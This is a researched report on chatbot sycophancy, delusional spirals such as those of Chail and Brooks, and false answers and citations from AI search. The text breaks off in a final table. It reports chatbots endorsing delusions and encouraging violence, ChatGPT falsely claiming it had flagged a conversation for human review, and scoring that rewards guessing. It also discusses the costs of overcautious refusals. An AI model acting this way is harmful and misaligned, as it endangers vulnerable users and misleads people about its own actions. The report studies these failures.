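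The second remedy does better than Chandra and colleagues' summary suggests. The informed user has a correct picture of how the chatbot works, so when she is 99% sure of something, she should be wrong only about 1% of the time. Averaged over all levels of sycophancy, she can therefore suffer a catastrophic spiral in at most about 1% of conversations. The researchers point out that even a very small rate would affect many people when a billion use chatbots. Real users also don't know exactly how their chatbot selects its responses, so few of them would get the full benefit.

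The model leaves out much of what happens to real people. The simulated user can't ask a friend, look something up or close the app. She has no emotional stake in the answer, and the chatbot has no memory or warmth. Real beliefs are also rarely a choice between two claims, and most people don't start out thinking there is a 50% chance that they have discovered a law of nature. Chandra and colleagues found that spirals were rarer when the simulated user started out more confident in the truth, although sycophancy still increased them.

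The estimate that real chatbots are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time is doubtful. It comes from SycEval, a test that, according to Pulipaka and colleagues, counts any changed answer as sycophancy, even when the change was justified.

Chandra and colleagues argue that if ideal reasoners are vulnerable, we should not be surprised if ordinary people are too. This is reasonable as a warning against blaming the victims. But the user who suffers most in their simulations is ideal only in how she calculates, because she wrongly trusts the chatbot to be impartial. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have been less trusting. Chandra and colleagues' model gives a plausible mechanism, but as The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* points out, it can't show how often real users spiral. Evidence of that has to come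 from their conversations.

### How newer models score, and the opposite fault

In September 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Newer versions have since replaced those two. In 390 of the scenarios, the simulated user pressed for agreement, praise or a slanted piece of writing. One user, for example, was anxious about a performance review and wanted help to justify manipulating test data. A language model judged each conversation by its worst moment.

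With a standard system prompt, the eight models failed in between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of these conversations, and five failed in roughly half or more. About a third of the failures were severe. The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so these rates don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. They also wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a DeepSeek model fail, kept that one. That model was also one of the eight tested, so its score probably looks worse than it should.

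The other 110 scenarios tested for the opposite fault, in which a chatbot gets the facts right but ignores or dismisses what the user has said about their feelings or circumstances. For example, if a user has just been humiliated for saying that the earth is flat, a good reply would say that the earth is round and also acknowledge the humiliation. Seven of the eight models rarely failed these scenarios. Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model, failed most often, in 26% of these conversations.

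The researchers then changed the system prompt. In one version, they told the model to put accuracy first. In another, they kept similar rules about accuracy but also asked for proportionate warmth.

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
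| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

A few sentences of instruction removed most of the sycophancy, which suggests that these models can often identify the better answer but do not give it by default. However, the accuracy prompt made all eight models colder, and about half of the new failures were severe. The third prompt mostly avoided this problem in the four models that received it. Its results probably overstate how well it works, since the researchers adjusted it by hand to do well on their own test.

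Making a chatbot less sycophantic can also make it too negative. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. When OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing GPT-4o, it said it was working to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses".

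*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that efforts to stop a model from giving in to users can also make it worse at revising its answers when it should. Pulipaka and colleagues also looked for this problem, and found no case in their 16 main test runs of a model keeping its position after the user had given it good evidence against it. But they changed only the models' instructions, and retraining a model might have different effects.

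Most users never see the system prompt, but they can add their own instructions. Cheng's team found that even having a model start its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical, according to Stanford Report.

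## When a chatbot supports a delusion or a plan to do harm

A chatbot's agreement does the most harm when the user is losing touch with reality or thinking of hurting someone. In psychiatry, a delusion is a belief that a person holds firmly despite evidence against it. News reports often say that a chatbot "validated" such a belief, but the word can mean four different things.

The simplest case is a chatbot agreeing with a user's false belief. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot that agreed with a user who claimed to have supernatural powers.

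A chatbot can also add to a user's false belief. Another user in the same study asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot made up "Stillness Wave Theory", a supposed framework for physics. The user went on to develop it with the chatbot and ended up with a more elaborate false belief than they started with.

A chatbot can go further and encourage a user to act on a delusion. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he threatened to kill its employees. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

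Finally, a chatbot can say nothing false and still fail to direct a person in crisis to help. McGill University describes a test in which researchers presented Google's Gemini with subtle delusions, then said they were leaving to share their message with the world. Gemini wished them "profound clarity" and missed the signs of a crisis.

Acknowledging someone's pain or anger is different from all of these. Moore and colleagues cite clinical research suggesting that talking about thoughts of suicide or violence can help people. A chatbot can tell a man it understands why he is furious with his brother, as long as it doesn't endorse his plan to attack his brother.

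### Role play and belief in the case of Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer stopped 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. For the previous three weeks he had been exchanging messages with "Sarai", an artificial companion he had created in the app Replika. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out many of these messages by date.

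Some of the messages look like a game. Chail called himself a Sith, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*, and on 9 December the chatbot proposed what may have been romantic role play. His message of 5 December, in which he said he was an assassin and asked whether Sarai still loved him, could have been part of the same fantasy.

Later messages referred to the real world. On 11 December, Chail mentioned testing a product to hide his scent. On 17 December, he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Five days later, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right. Even if the model was only continuing a story, its reply encouraged a real plan.

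Other replies discouraged Chail. On 11 December the chatbot told him that his purpose was to live, and on Christmas Eve that it would never let him die, though it also agreed that they would be united in death. Chail told the police that he remembered the first of these replies while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it. The judge accepted this.

Three psychiatrists disagreed about how much of the fantasy Chail believed. Professor Blackwood, for the prosecution, thought Chail had always been able to recognise that he was talking to software, but that its supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions. Dr Hafferty, who had treated him, thought Chail sometimes tested whether Sarai was real but did not accept the results. On 18 December, for example, Chail asked whether the chatbot's love had been a lie, and it replied that it was "a robot through and through".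 The next day it told him their love was real. The judge concluded that by Christmas Day Chail was psychotic, meaning he had lost touch with reality, and was deluded in believing that he was communicating with an angel through the app.

Reminding the user that the chatbot is a machine does little good if a later message contradicts the reminder. If the user connects a story to real people, dates and preparations, that is a better sign that it has stopped being fiction, but this sign may come late. One person Moore and colleagues studied began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

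The chatbot did not give Chail the idea. He told Blackwood that he had formed the plan in early 2021, and he bought the crossbow in November, before he installed the app. The judge found that the idea also predated Chail's mental illness, and sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a secure hospital.

### How Allan Brooks entered a spiral and left it

Chail already had a plan when he opened the app, but Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, started with a question about the number pi in May 2025. He had used ChatGPT for everyday queries for a couple of years before that. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) includes his account. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the whole conversation, which ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study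 of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes his findings.

| Stage | What Brooks did | What ChatGPT added |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Asked about pi and discussed the nature of mathematics | The claim that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world |
| First doubts | Objected that he hadn't graduated from high school | The suggestion that his unusual perspective was an advantage |
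| Escalation | Continued with the theory | The claim that his mathematics could break encryption |
| Action | Warned authorities in the US and Canada | The security threats that he was warning them about |
| Exit | Got no response, then took the claims to Gemini | An admission, once he confronted it, that none of it was real |
| Aftermath | Complained about what had happened | False claims that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI |

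ChatGPT did much more than agree with Brooks. He asked a question and raised a reasonable doubt, and the chatbot came up with the supposed discovery and danger and gave him a reason to ignore his doubt. By the end he also believed that their mathematics had made ChatGPT sentient and that he had found a message from aliens.

Events outside the conversation ended the spiral. Brooks began to lose his certainty when the authorities didn't respond, and he lost the rest when Gemini eventually told him that the claims were impossible. Gemini may have done better partly because it wasn't continuing a 300-hour conversation. But it isn't a dependable way to end a delusion, since it has also encouraged delusions in tests.

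A man in New York State whom Michigan Public calls James had a similar delusion. He believed that ChatGPT was sentient and spent $900 on a computer set-up to free it from OpenAI. He came out of the delusion in a similar way, when he read a newspaper article about Brooks and recognised his own story.

After Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it told him that it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident", which it had no ability to do. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether it was true. Like the Replit agent's false statement that its user couldn't restore his database, the claim misled Brooks about efforts to fix the problem.

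Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff and described the psychological harm. According to Adler, most of their replies were generic or irrelevant, such as advice about personalisation settings. Adler also found that OpenAI had classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that could detect ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks. But the company had not connected them to anything that would act on the results.

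The episode lasted about three weeks. Brooks says he had suicidal thoughts afterward and is now in therapy. He helped found the Human Line, a support group with around 200 members, and is one of several people suing OpenAI.

### What the chat logs of 19 harmed users contain

Moore and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots, according to the users or their families. The researchers found some participants through a survey, which they advertised through announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. They found others through the Human Line and a few through journalists. They left out logs that were not in English, were hard for software to read or showed no signs of delusion.

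The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming to be sentient. There were too many messages to code by hand, so a Gemini model read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. They then checked 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. Across the 560 checks, the model agreed with the majority of human reviewers 77.9% of the time.

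| What the message does | Sender | Share of the sender's messages | Flagged messages in the check that reviewers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises or encourages the user | Chatbot | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Brings in mystical themes, such as awakening | Chatbot | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | Chatbot | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresents what the chatbot can do | Chatbot | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
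| Restates what the user said | Chatbot | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies that the chatbot is sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Endorses a delusion | User | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The percentages are averages of the participants' individual rates. This keeps one person, whose log contains almost a third of all the messages, from dominating the results.

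The last column shows which findings to trust. Chatbots in these logs often implied that they were sentient. But the true rate for the "grand significance" label could be about 12% instead of 37.5% if reviewers would reject most of those labels, as they did in the small check.

The paper puts the share of chatbot messages showing some form of sycophancy at more than 80% in its introduction and more than 70% in its results. Both figures are very high, but the category includes restating what the user said, which a good listener also does. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so it can't establish which of these behaviours are specific to spirals.

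After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, conversations tended to continue more than twice as long as they did after other messages at a similar point. Claims of sentience by the chatbot were associated with conversations at least 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, or they may be more common in conversations with people who are already absorbed.

Two of the researchers read every message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. They then estimated how often each kind of response appeared in the next three messages.

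| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One response can count in more than one row. The last figure conflicts with the paper's text, which gives 17% as the rate at which chatbots encouraged violence. The 17% is probably a mistake, because it matches the rate at which they discouraged violence, and the introduction gives the rate at which they encouraged violent thoughts as a third of cases.

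Even the one-third figure is uncertain. The two researchers checked the users' messages by hand, but the Gemini model coded the chatbots' responses. Reviewers confirmed only three of the ten messages that the model had flagged as facilitating violence, and only three of the ten it had flagged for self-harm. The users' statements also came from few people. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. The logs show that chatbots sometimes encouraged people in a crisis, but they aren't enough to reliably estimate how often.

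### How many people are affected

Hospital records give a broader view than volunteers can. Olsen and colleagues, at Aarhus in Denmark, screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Moore and colleagues report that Olsen's team found 38 patients whose case notes indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful part.

This is probably an undercount, since a psychiatrist may never ask about chatbots and a patient may not mention them. But the notes can't show that the chatbots caused anything. All these people were already psychiatric patients, and someone may use a chatbot more because their delusions are getting worse. To tell whether chatbot use worsens delusions or results from them, researchers would need to know how similar patients fared without chatbots.

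OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure equals about 560,000 people and the second about 1.2 million.

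These estimates could be far off. If the company's software wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers greatly. The software may also miss people who hide their distress or describe it indirectly. The figures count people who show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. The Aarhus result also works out at 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence, because that figure is the share of psychiatric patients with suspected harm.

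### Whether chatbots make people ill

"AI psychosis" is a popular name for these cases but not a diagnosis. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* applies it both to people who develop delusions while using chatbots heavily and to people whose existing delusions deepen. Another possibility is that people who would have become ill anyway now happen to talk to chatbots.

Of the cases here, Brooks's best supports the view that a chatbot can cause a delusion in someone who was well. He says he had no history of mental illness, and in the transcript ChatGPT introduces much of what he came to believe. But people can be vulnerable without a diagnosis, and we can't tell from a single case what would have happened without the chatbot.

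Even when delusions follow heavy chatbot use, the chatbot may not be the cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Over the previous three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and had spent a week with cold symptoms and no sleep, and her doctors tested her extensively for a physical illness.

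Many researchers favour the view that chatbots worsen an existing vulnerability. Researchers interviewed by Columbia Magazine had no reason to think that chatbot use alone could cause psychosis, and suspected that the people in the reported cases were already close to serious illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on one patient, the clinicians did not consider the chatbot the primary cause, but thought it had interacted with other factors to affect the patient's behaviour, treatment and deterioration.

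A plausible mechanism comes from models of psychosis, cited by Moore and colleagues, in which an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion if other people affirm it without question. A sycophantic chatbot may affirm such an idea at any hour and for as long as the user likes, whereas a friend would usually express some doubt.

The third reading is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. People had delusions about technology long before chatbots existed, and a 1919 paper described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. Chatbots are also so widely used that some users are bound to become ill by coincidence. Columbia Magazine reports that more than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were about a tenth of the world's population, so if they had an average risk,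 around 100,000 of them would develop one of these disorders each year even if ChatGPT had no effect.

Coincidence can't explain the content of the beliefs, though. In several of the Stanford logs, as in Brooks's conversation, the chatbot introduced theories or dangers that the user had not mentioned. The second reading therefore fits the detailed cases best, and the first could still be true of a few people. But *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the psychiatric literature, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

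Following a large population over several years would help settle the matter, as would data that companies already have. If spirals became rarer after a company changed its model, while people used the chatbot as much as before, that would be good evidence that the model's behaviour matters. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers.

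### Evidence of benefit, and what caution can cost

Chatbots can also help people in distress. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which US adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot improved significantly more than those on a waiting list. The trial doesn't show that this chatbot matches a therapist, or that a general chatbot would help as much.

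The evidence that chatbots prevent suicide is weaker but hard to dismiss. A commenter on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a peer-reviewed study of Replika users from late 2021, about when Chail was using the app. Without being asked, 3% of the users said that the chatbot had prevented them from attempting suicide. Nobody can verify such reports, and people who had come to harm were probably less likely to take part. Still, anyone counting the cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide should also consider those in which it helped.

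Chatbots could help many people with their mental health. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that about a quarter to a half of chatbot users in various surveys have used one for this purpose. Some have little access to professional care. A chatbot that refuses to discuss dark thoughts, or answers every mention of them with a crisis line number, may cut off the only conversation the person is having about them. Moore and colleagues found that many of their participants went through repeated crises while using a chatbot, and suggest that crisis numbers may not work for everyone.

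Overcaution also affects people who are not in crisis. Suppose that 7 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector correctly classifies 99% of the people with these signs and 99% of those without them. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 693 and wrongly flag 9,993, or about 14 false alarms for every correct one. A gentle question would barely inconvenience the people wrongly flagged, but they might reasonably resent a lecture or a blocked conversation. Many of those lectures and blocks would go to novelists and historians.

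Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist and one of Moore's co-authors, helped test language models as therapists. The models sometimes enabled suicidal thinking and confirmed delusions. Chancellor told Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that she worries people "confuse feeling good with therapeutic progress".

### What companies changed, and how newer models did in tests

In September 2025, OpenAI said it had begun sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI also planned stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to add trusted contacts. In October, the company updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It also expanded access to crisis lines and added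 reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Another company, Character.AI, announced that it would end open-ended role play for users under 18.

OpenAI tested the updated GPT-5 on conversations chosen because earlier models tended to handle them badly. Clinicians compared GPT-5's replies with GPT-4o's, and an automated test measured how often GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines.

| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Earlier GPT-5 followed the guidelines | Updated GPT-5 followed the guidelines |
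|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' results are less impressive than the automated ones. A 39% reduction still leaves more than half of GPT-4o's bad replies, at least in these difficult conversations. The automated scores probably overstate the improvement, because OpenAI wrote the guidelines, trained the model to follow them and then measured whether it did. The clinicians' ratings are a better check, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

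Independent tests also suggest progress, but not by every company. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London invented a user with symptoms of psychosis and compared how several chatbots responded. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions and isolated the user, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the user. Grok answered one confused message with equally confused poetry, including the line "slipping is the point".

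In *DelusionEval* (2026), the researchers gave the models the history of one simulated conversation and coded 200 items by hand. A chatbot that handles this invented person well might still fail with someone whose delusion is less obvious. *DelusionEval* also describes two earlier tests. One found that many models confirmed delusions, and the other found that every model it covered reinforced them. None of these tests used real conversations between users and chatbots.

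The Stanford logs record real conversations, and GPT-5 was involved in 11.8% of the messages labeled with a model's name. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 messages too, but had too little data to say whether GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o. Many of those messages may also predate OpenAI's October update.

Another weakness of the tests is that their conversations are short. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes 34-turn conversations with simulated users that imitate the style of real people's Reddit posts, while the longest conversation in the Stanford logs had 5,067 messages. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the risk builds up over days or weeks, so evaluators should judge how a conversation develops, not just the final reply. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. It reports that its latest models stayed more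 than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide, but it doesn't say how long they were.

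## How AI search produces false answers and false citations

In the invented example, an AI search tool gave a tenant a false ten-day deadline for the return of her deposit and linked to a real page that contained no such rule. AI search works in several steps, and any of them can go wrong.

### One question on its way through the tool

The tool first turns the question into searches. Google's *AI features and your website* describes "query fan-out", in which the software runs several related searches. For the tenant, these might be "deposit return deadline" and "penalty for keeping a deposit". If the searches drop the country she lives in, she may get a rule that is correct in another country, and it will look like an answer to her question.

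The tool then retrieves and ranks pages, which are often not the ones an ordinary search would show. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 to study the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its ordinary results. Nearly 30% of the websites cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Fan-out may explain some of this, because a page that ranks badly for the user's own words can rank well for a related search. On average, the cited sites were more credible than those on the first page. An earlier study found the opposite, but it sorted sites into broad categories, while Xu and colleagues used a numerical score for each site.

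A credible site can still have an outdated page, as in the earlier example of last year's tax rate. A retrieved page may also have been written by another language model. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found AI-written pages among the citations of four popular AI search engines. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research, describes an audit in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, so the figure is rough. A model that draws on AI-written pages can repeat claims that another model made up.

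Next, the software picks out the passages that seem most relevant. A passage can mean something different out of context. A paragraph about deposits may apply only to student housing, for example, and the only mention of this may be in a heading that the software leaves out.

The model then writes an answer from the passages. It can misread them, for instance by turning a deadline for complaints into a deadline for repayment. The passages may also lack the detail the question calls for. The charity's page might explain that landlords have to return deposits but give no deadline. Sentences about legal deadlines usually contain a number, so the model is likely to produce one even if the passages don't supply it, using patterns learned in training. This could be where the tenant's ten days came from. The sentence she reads is then partly based on a source and partly a guess, and nothing shows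 her which part is the guess.

Finally, the tool attaches links. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes three ways to attach them. In Perplexity and ChatGPT's search mode, the model adds reference markers while writing the answer, so it can cite a page that doesn't support the sentence. Claude's search mode selects passages first and then writes only from those. This makes invention harder, but the answer will omit any relevant passage the model didn't select. Other systems finish the answer first and then use a separate program to find sources. That program may accept a page that is about the same subject but doesn't support the answer.

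### A bad source and an invented source

Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Someone who searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza" got the advice to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce", as quoted in The Star's *Glue on pizza?* (2024). The advice came from an 11-year-old Reddit comment that was clearly a joke, according to Digital Trends.

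Another answer recommended eating rocks. Google's explanation of these errors, *AI Overviews*, traces the answer to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Almost no one had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and almost no serious pages discussed the question, so there was little besides the satire to draw on. Google calls this lack of content a "data void".

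In both cases the model summarised its source fairly accurately, but the source was a joke. The glue answer was false, but the model had not invented it, and a user who opened the link could have seen the problem immediately. Google responded by limiting the use of satire and forum posts and by not showing summaries for some kinds of search. Fortune (2024) reported in June that the glue answer still sometimes appeared.

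AI search tools sometimes cite sources that don't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and agents. When a link didn't work, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. If they found one, they classified the link as stale, meaning the page had once existed. Otherwise they classified it as invented. They classified between 3% and 13% of links as invented, depending on the system.

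Stale and invented links look the same to a user but have different causes. All the dead links from four OpenAI models with web search were invented, which suggests that the models composed some addresses instead of copying them from search results. But 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, had once worked. Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention lower bounds, but they would count a real page as invented if the archive never saved it, which could make the rates too high. Newer models have since replaced all ten systems.

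The tenant's link belongs to neither group, because it leads to a real page. To find similar mismatches between claims and sources, Xu and colleagues broke Google's summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, though some of that 7.0% may have had support in text that the researchers' software couldn't load. Google had written in 2024 that AI Overviews generally don't make things up as other products might. Xu and colleagues also found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether the claim matched it, so better sources alone wouldn't fix the problem.

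### Why models guess

When a model can't find a deadline in its passages, it often guesses instead of telling the user. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. The paper develops an argument they first made in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*.

The first half of the argument concerns pre-training. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of errors, in which a statement counts as "valid" if the model would produce it with more than a certain probability. The model will sort some statements wrongly. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

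rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of misclassified statements

The exact formula has two correction terms. Both are small if each question has many possible wrong answers and the model is well calibrated, meaning here that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text.

A pre-trained model will make errors about facts it has no way of learning, such as birthdays, which don't follow patterns the way spelling does. In a simplified setting, the share of these facts a model gets wrong is at least about the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often. A local rule about deposits probably appears much less often, so a model is more likely to get it wrong.

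Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but this often fails. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The second half of the argument is that developers score models in a way that rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in OpenAI's paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores none. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average if there is any chance of being right.

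Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point. The model with a 30% chance would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average by answering, so it does better to abstain.

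| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | One-point penalty (t = 0.5) | Three-point penalty (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The choice of score can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older model has the higher accuracy, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it averages −0.51 per question and the newer model averages −0.04.

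Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy scores discourage developers from reducing errors. They had four models, including GPT-5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of the questions, but its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this change. The researchers propose that benchmarks state the penalty for wrong answers in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and abstain when they are. With the scoring stated, double-checking improved all four models' scores at every penalty, although at zero penalty the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

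### Objections to the guessing argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, makes things up because of how it is built. It always has to produce a next token, and its probabilities reflect patterns in text, not knowledge of the world. Better scoring might therefore change how often it makes things up but could not remove the cause. They conclude that only an outside system that checks facts can do that.

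Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a language model has no direct way to check whether a sentence is true. But a model can still generate "I don't know", and GPT-5-thinking-mini gave some version of that answer to half of the SimpleQA questions. The double-checking experiment also shows that a model's own answers can help predict when it is likely to be wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov rely mainly on their own earlier work, in which a fact-checking system prevented all false answers. That system compared claims with a structured collection of facts, and no such collection covers every question people type into a search box.

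A second objection is commercial. An essay republished by Live Science argues that people would abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions, and that estimating confidence would make each answer more expensive. Double-checking does cost more, because the model has to generate two answers and compare them. The 30% figure is less well supported. The essay says it comes from the paper's analysis, but the 20% in the birthday example is hypothetical, not an estimate of how many everyday questions a model can't answer. An AI search tool can also be useful when it abstains. It could show the tenant the charity's page and tell her that the page gives no deadline.

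The essay's claim that invention is mathematically inevitable also goes further than the proof, which applies only to models whose probabilities still match their training text. A model that always declined to answer would never invent anything, but it would not be useful.

The objection with the best evidence is that models may ignore the stated penalty. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold, which had little effect even when Moon told them the probability that their answer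 was correct.

The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did better, abstaining more as the penalty rose. But with penalties of three or nine points, all four still scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining from every question. Stating the penalty in the question gives developers a better target, but they would still have to train models to respond to the penalty.

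*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that changing a benchmark directly affects training only when the benchmark is also used as training data. Otherwise, the change works only if developers care about the new scores.

### Why retrieval reduces invention without ending it

Retrieval helps most with facts that a model can't reliably learn in pre-training, such as a rule that appeared only once in its training text. If the software finds the page and gives the model the relevant passage, the model is likely to state the rule correctly.

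This works only if the search finds the right passage. According to OpenAI's paper, the scoring argument also applies to models with search, because a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess when the search returns nothing useful. Retrieval may not help with miscalculations either, such as miscounting the letters in a word. In the tenant's case, the model could find the correct rule and still work out the wrong date from it.

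### Which checks catch which errors

Developers can add checks between the model's draft and the user's screen, but each check catches only some of the errors.

| Error | Does the link work? | Does the page support the claim? | What could catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented link | No | There is no page | Opening the link |
| Claim missing from the page | Yes | No | Comparing the claim with the page |
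| Outdated page | Yes | Yes | Looking for a newer source |
| Joke or unreliable page | Yes | Yes | Comparing several sources |
| Rule from another country | Yes | Yes | Comparing the answer with the original question |

Links are the easiest thing to check. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program, urlhealth, that opens a link and looks for it in the Wayback Machine if it is dead. They let three models use it to correct their own citations while answering 435 questions written by experts.

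| Model | Dead links without the program | Dead links with it |
|---|---|---|
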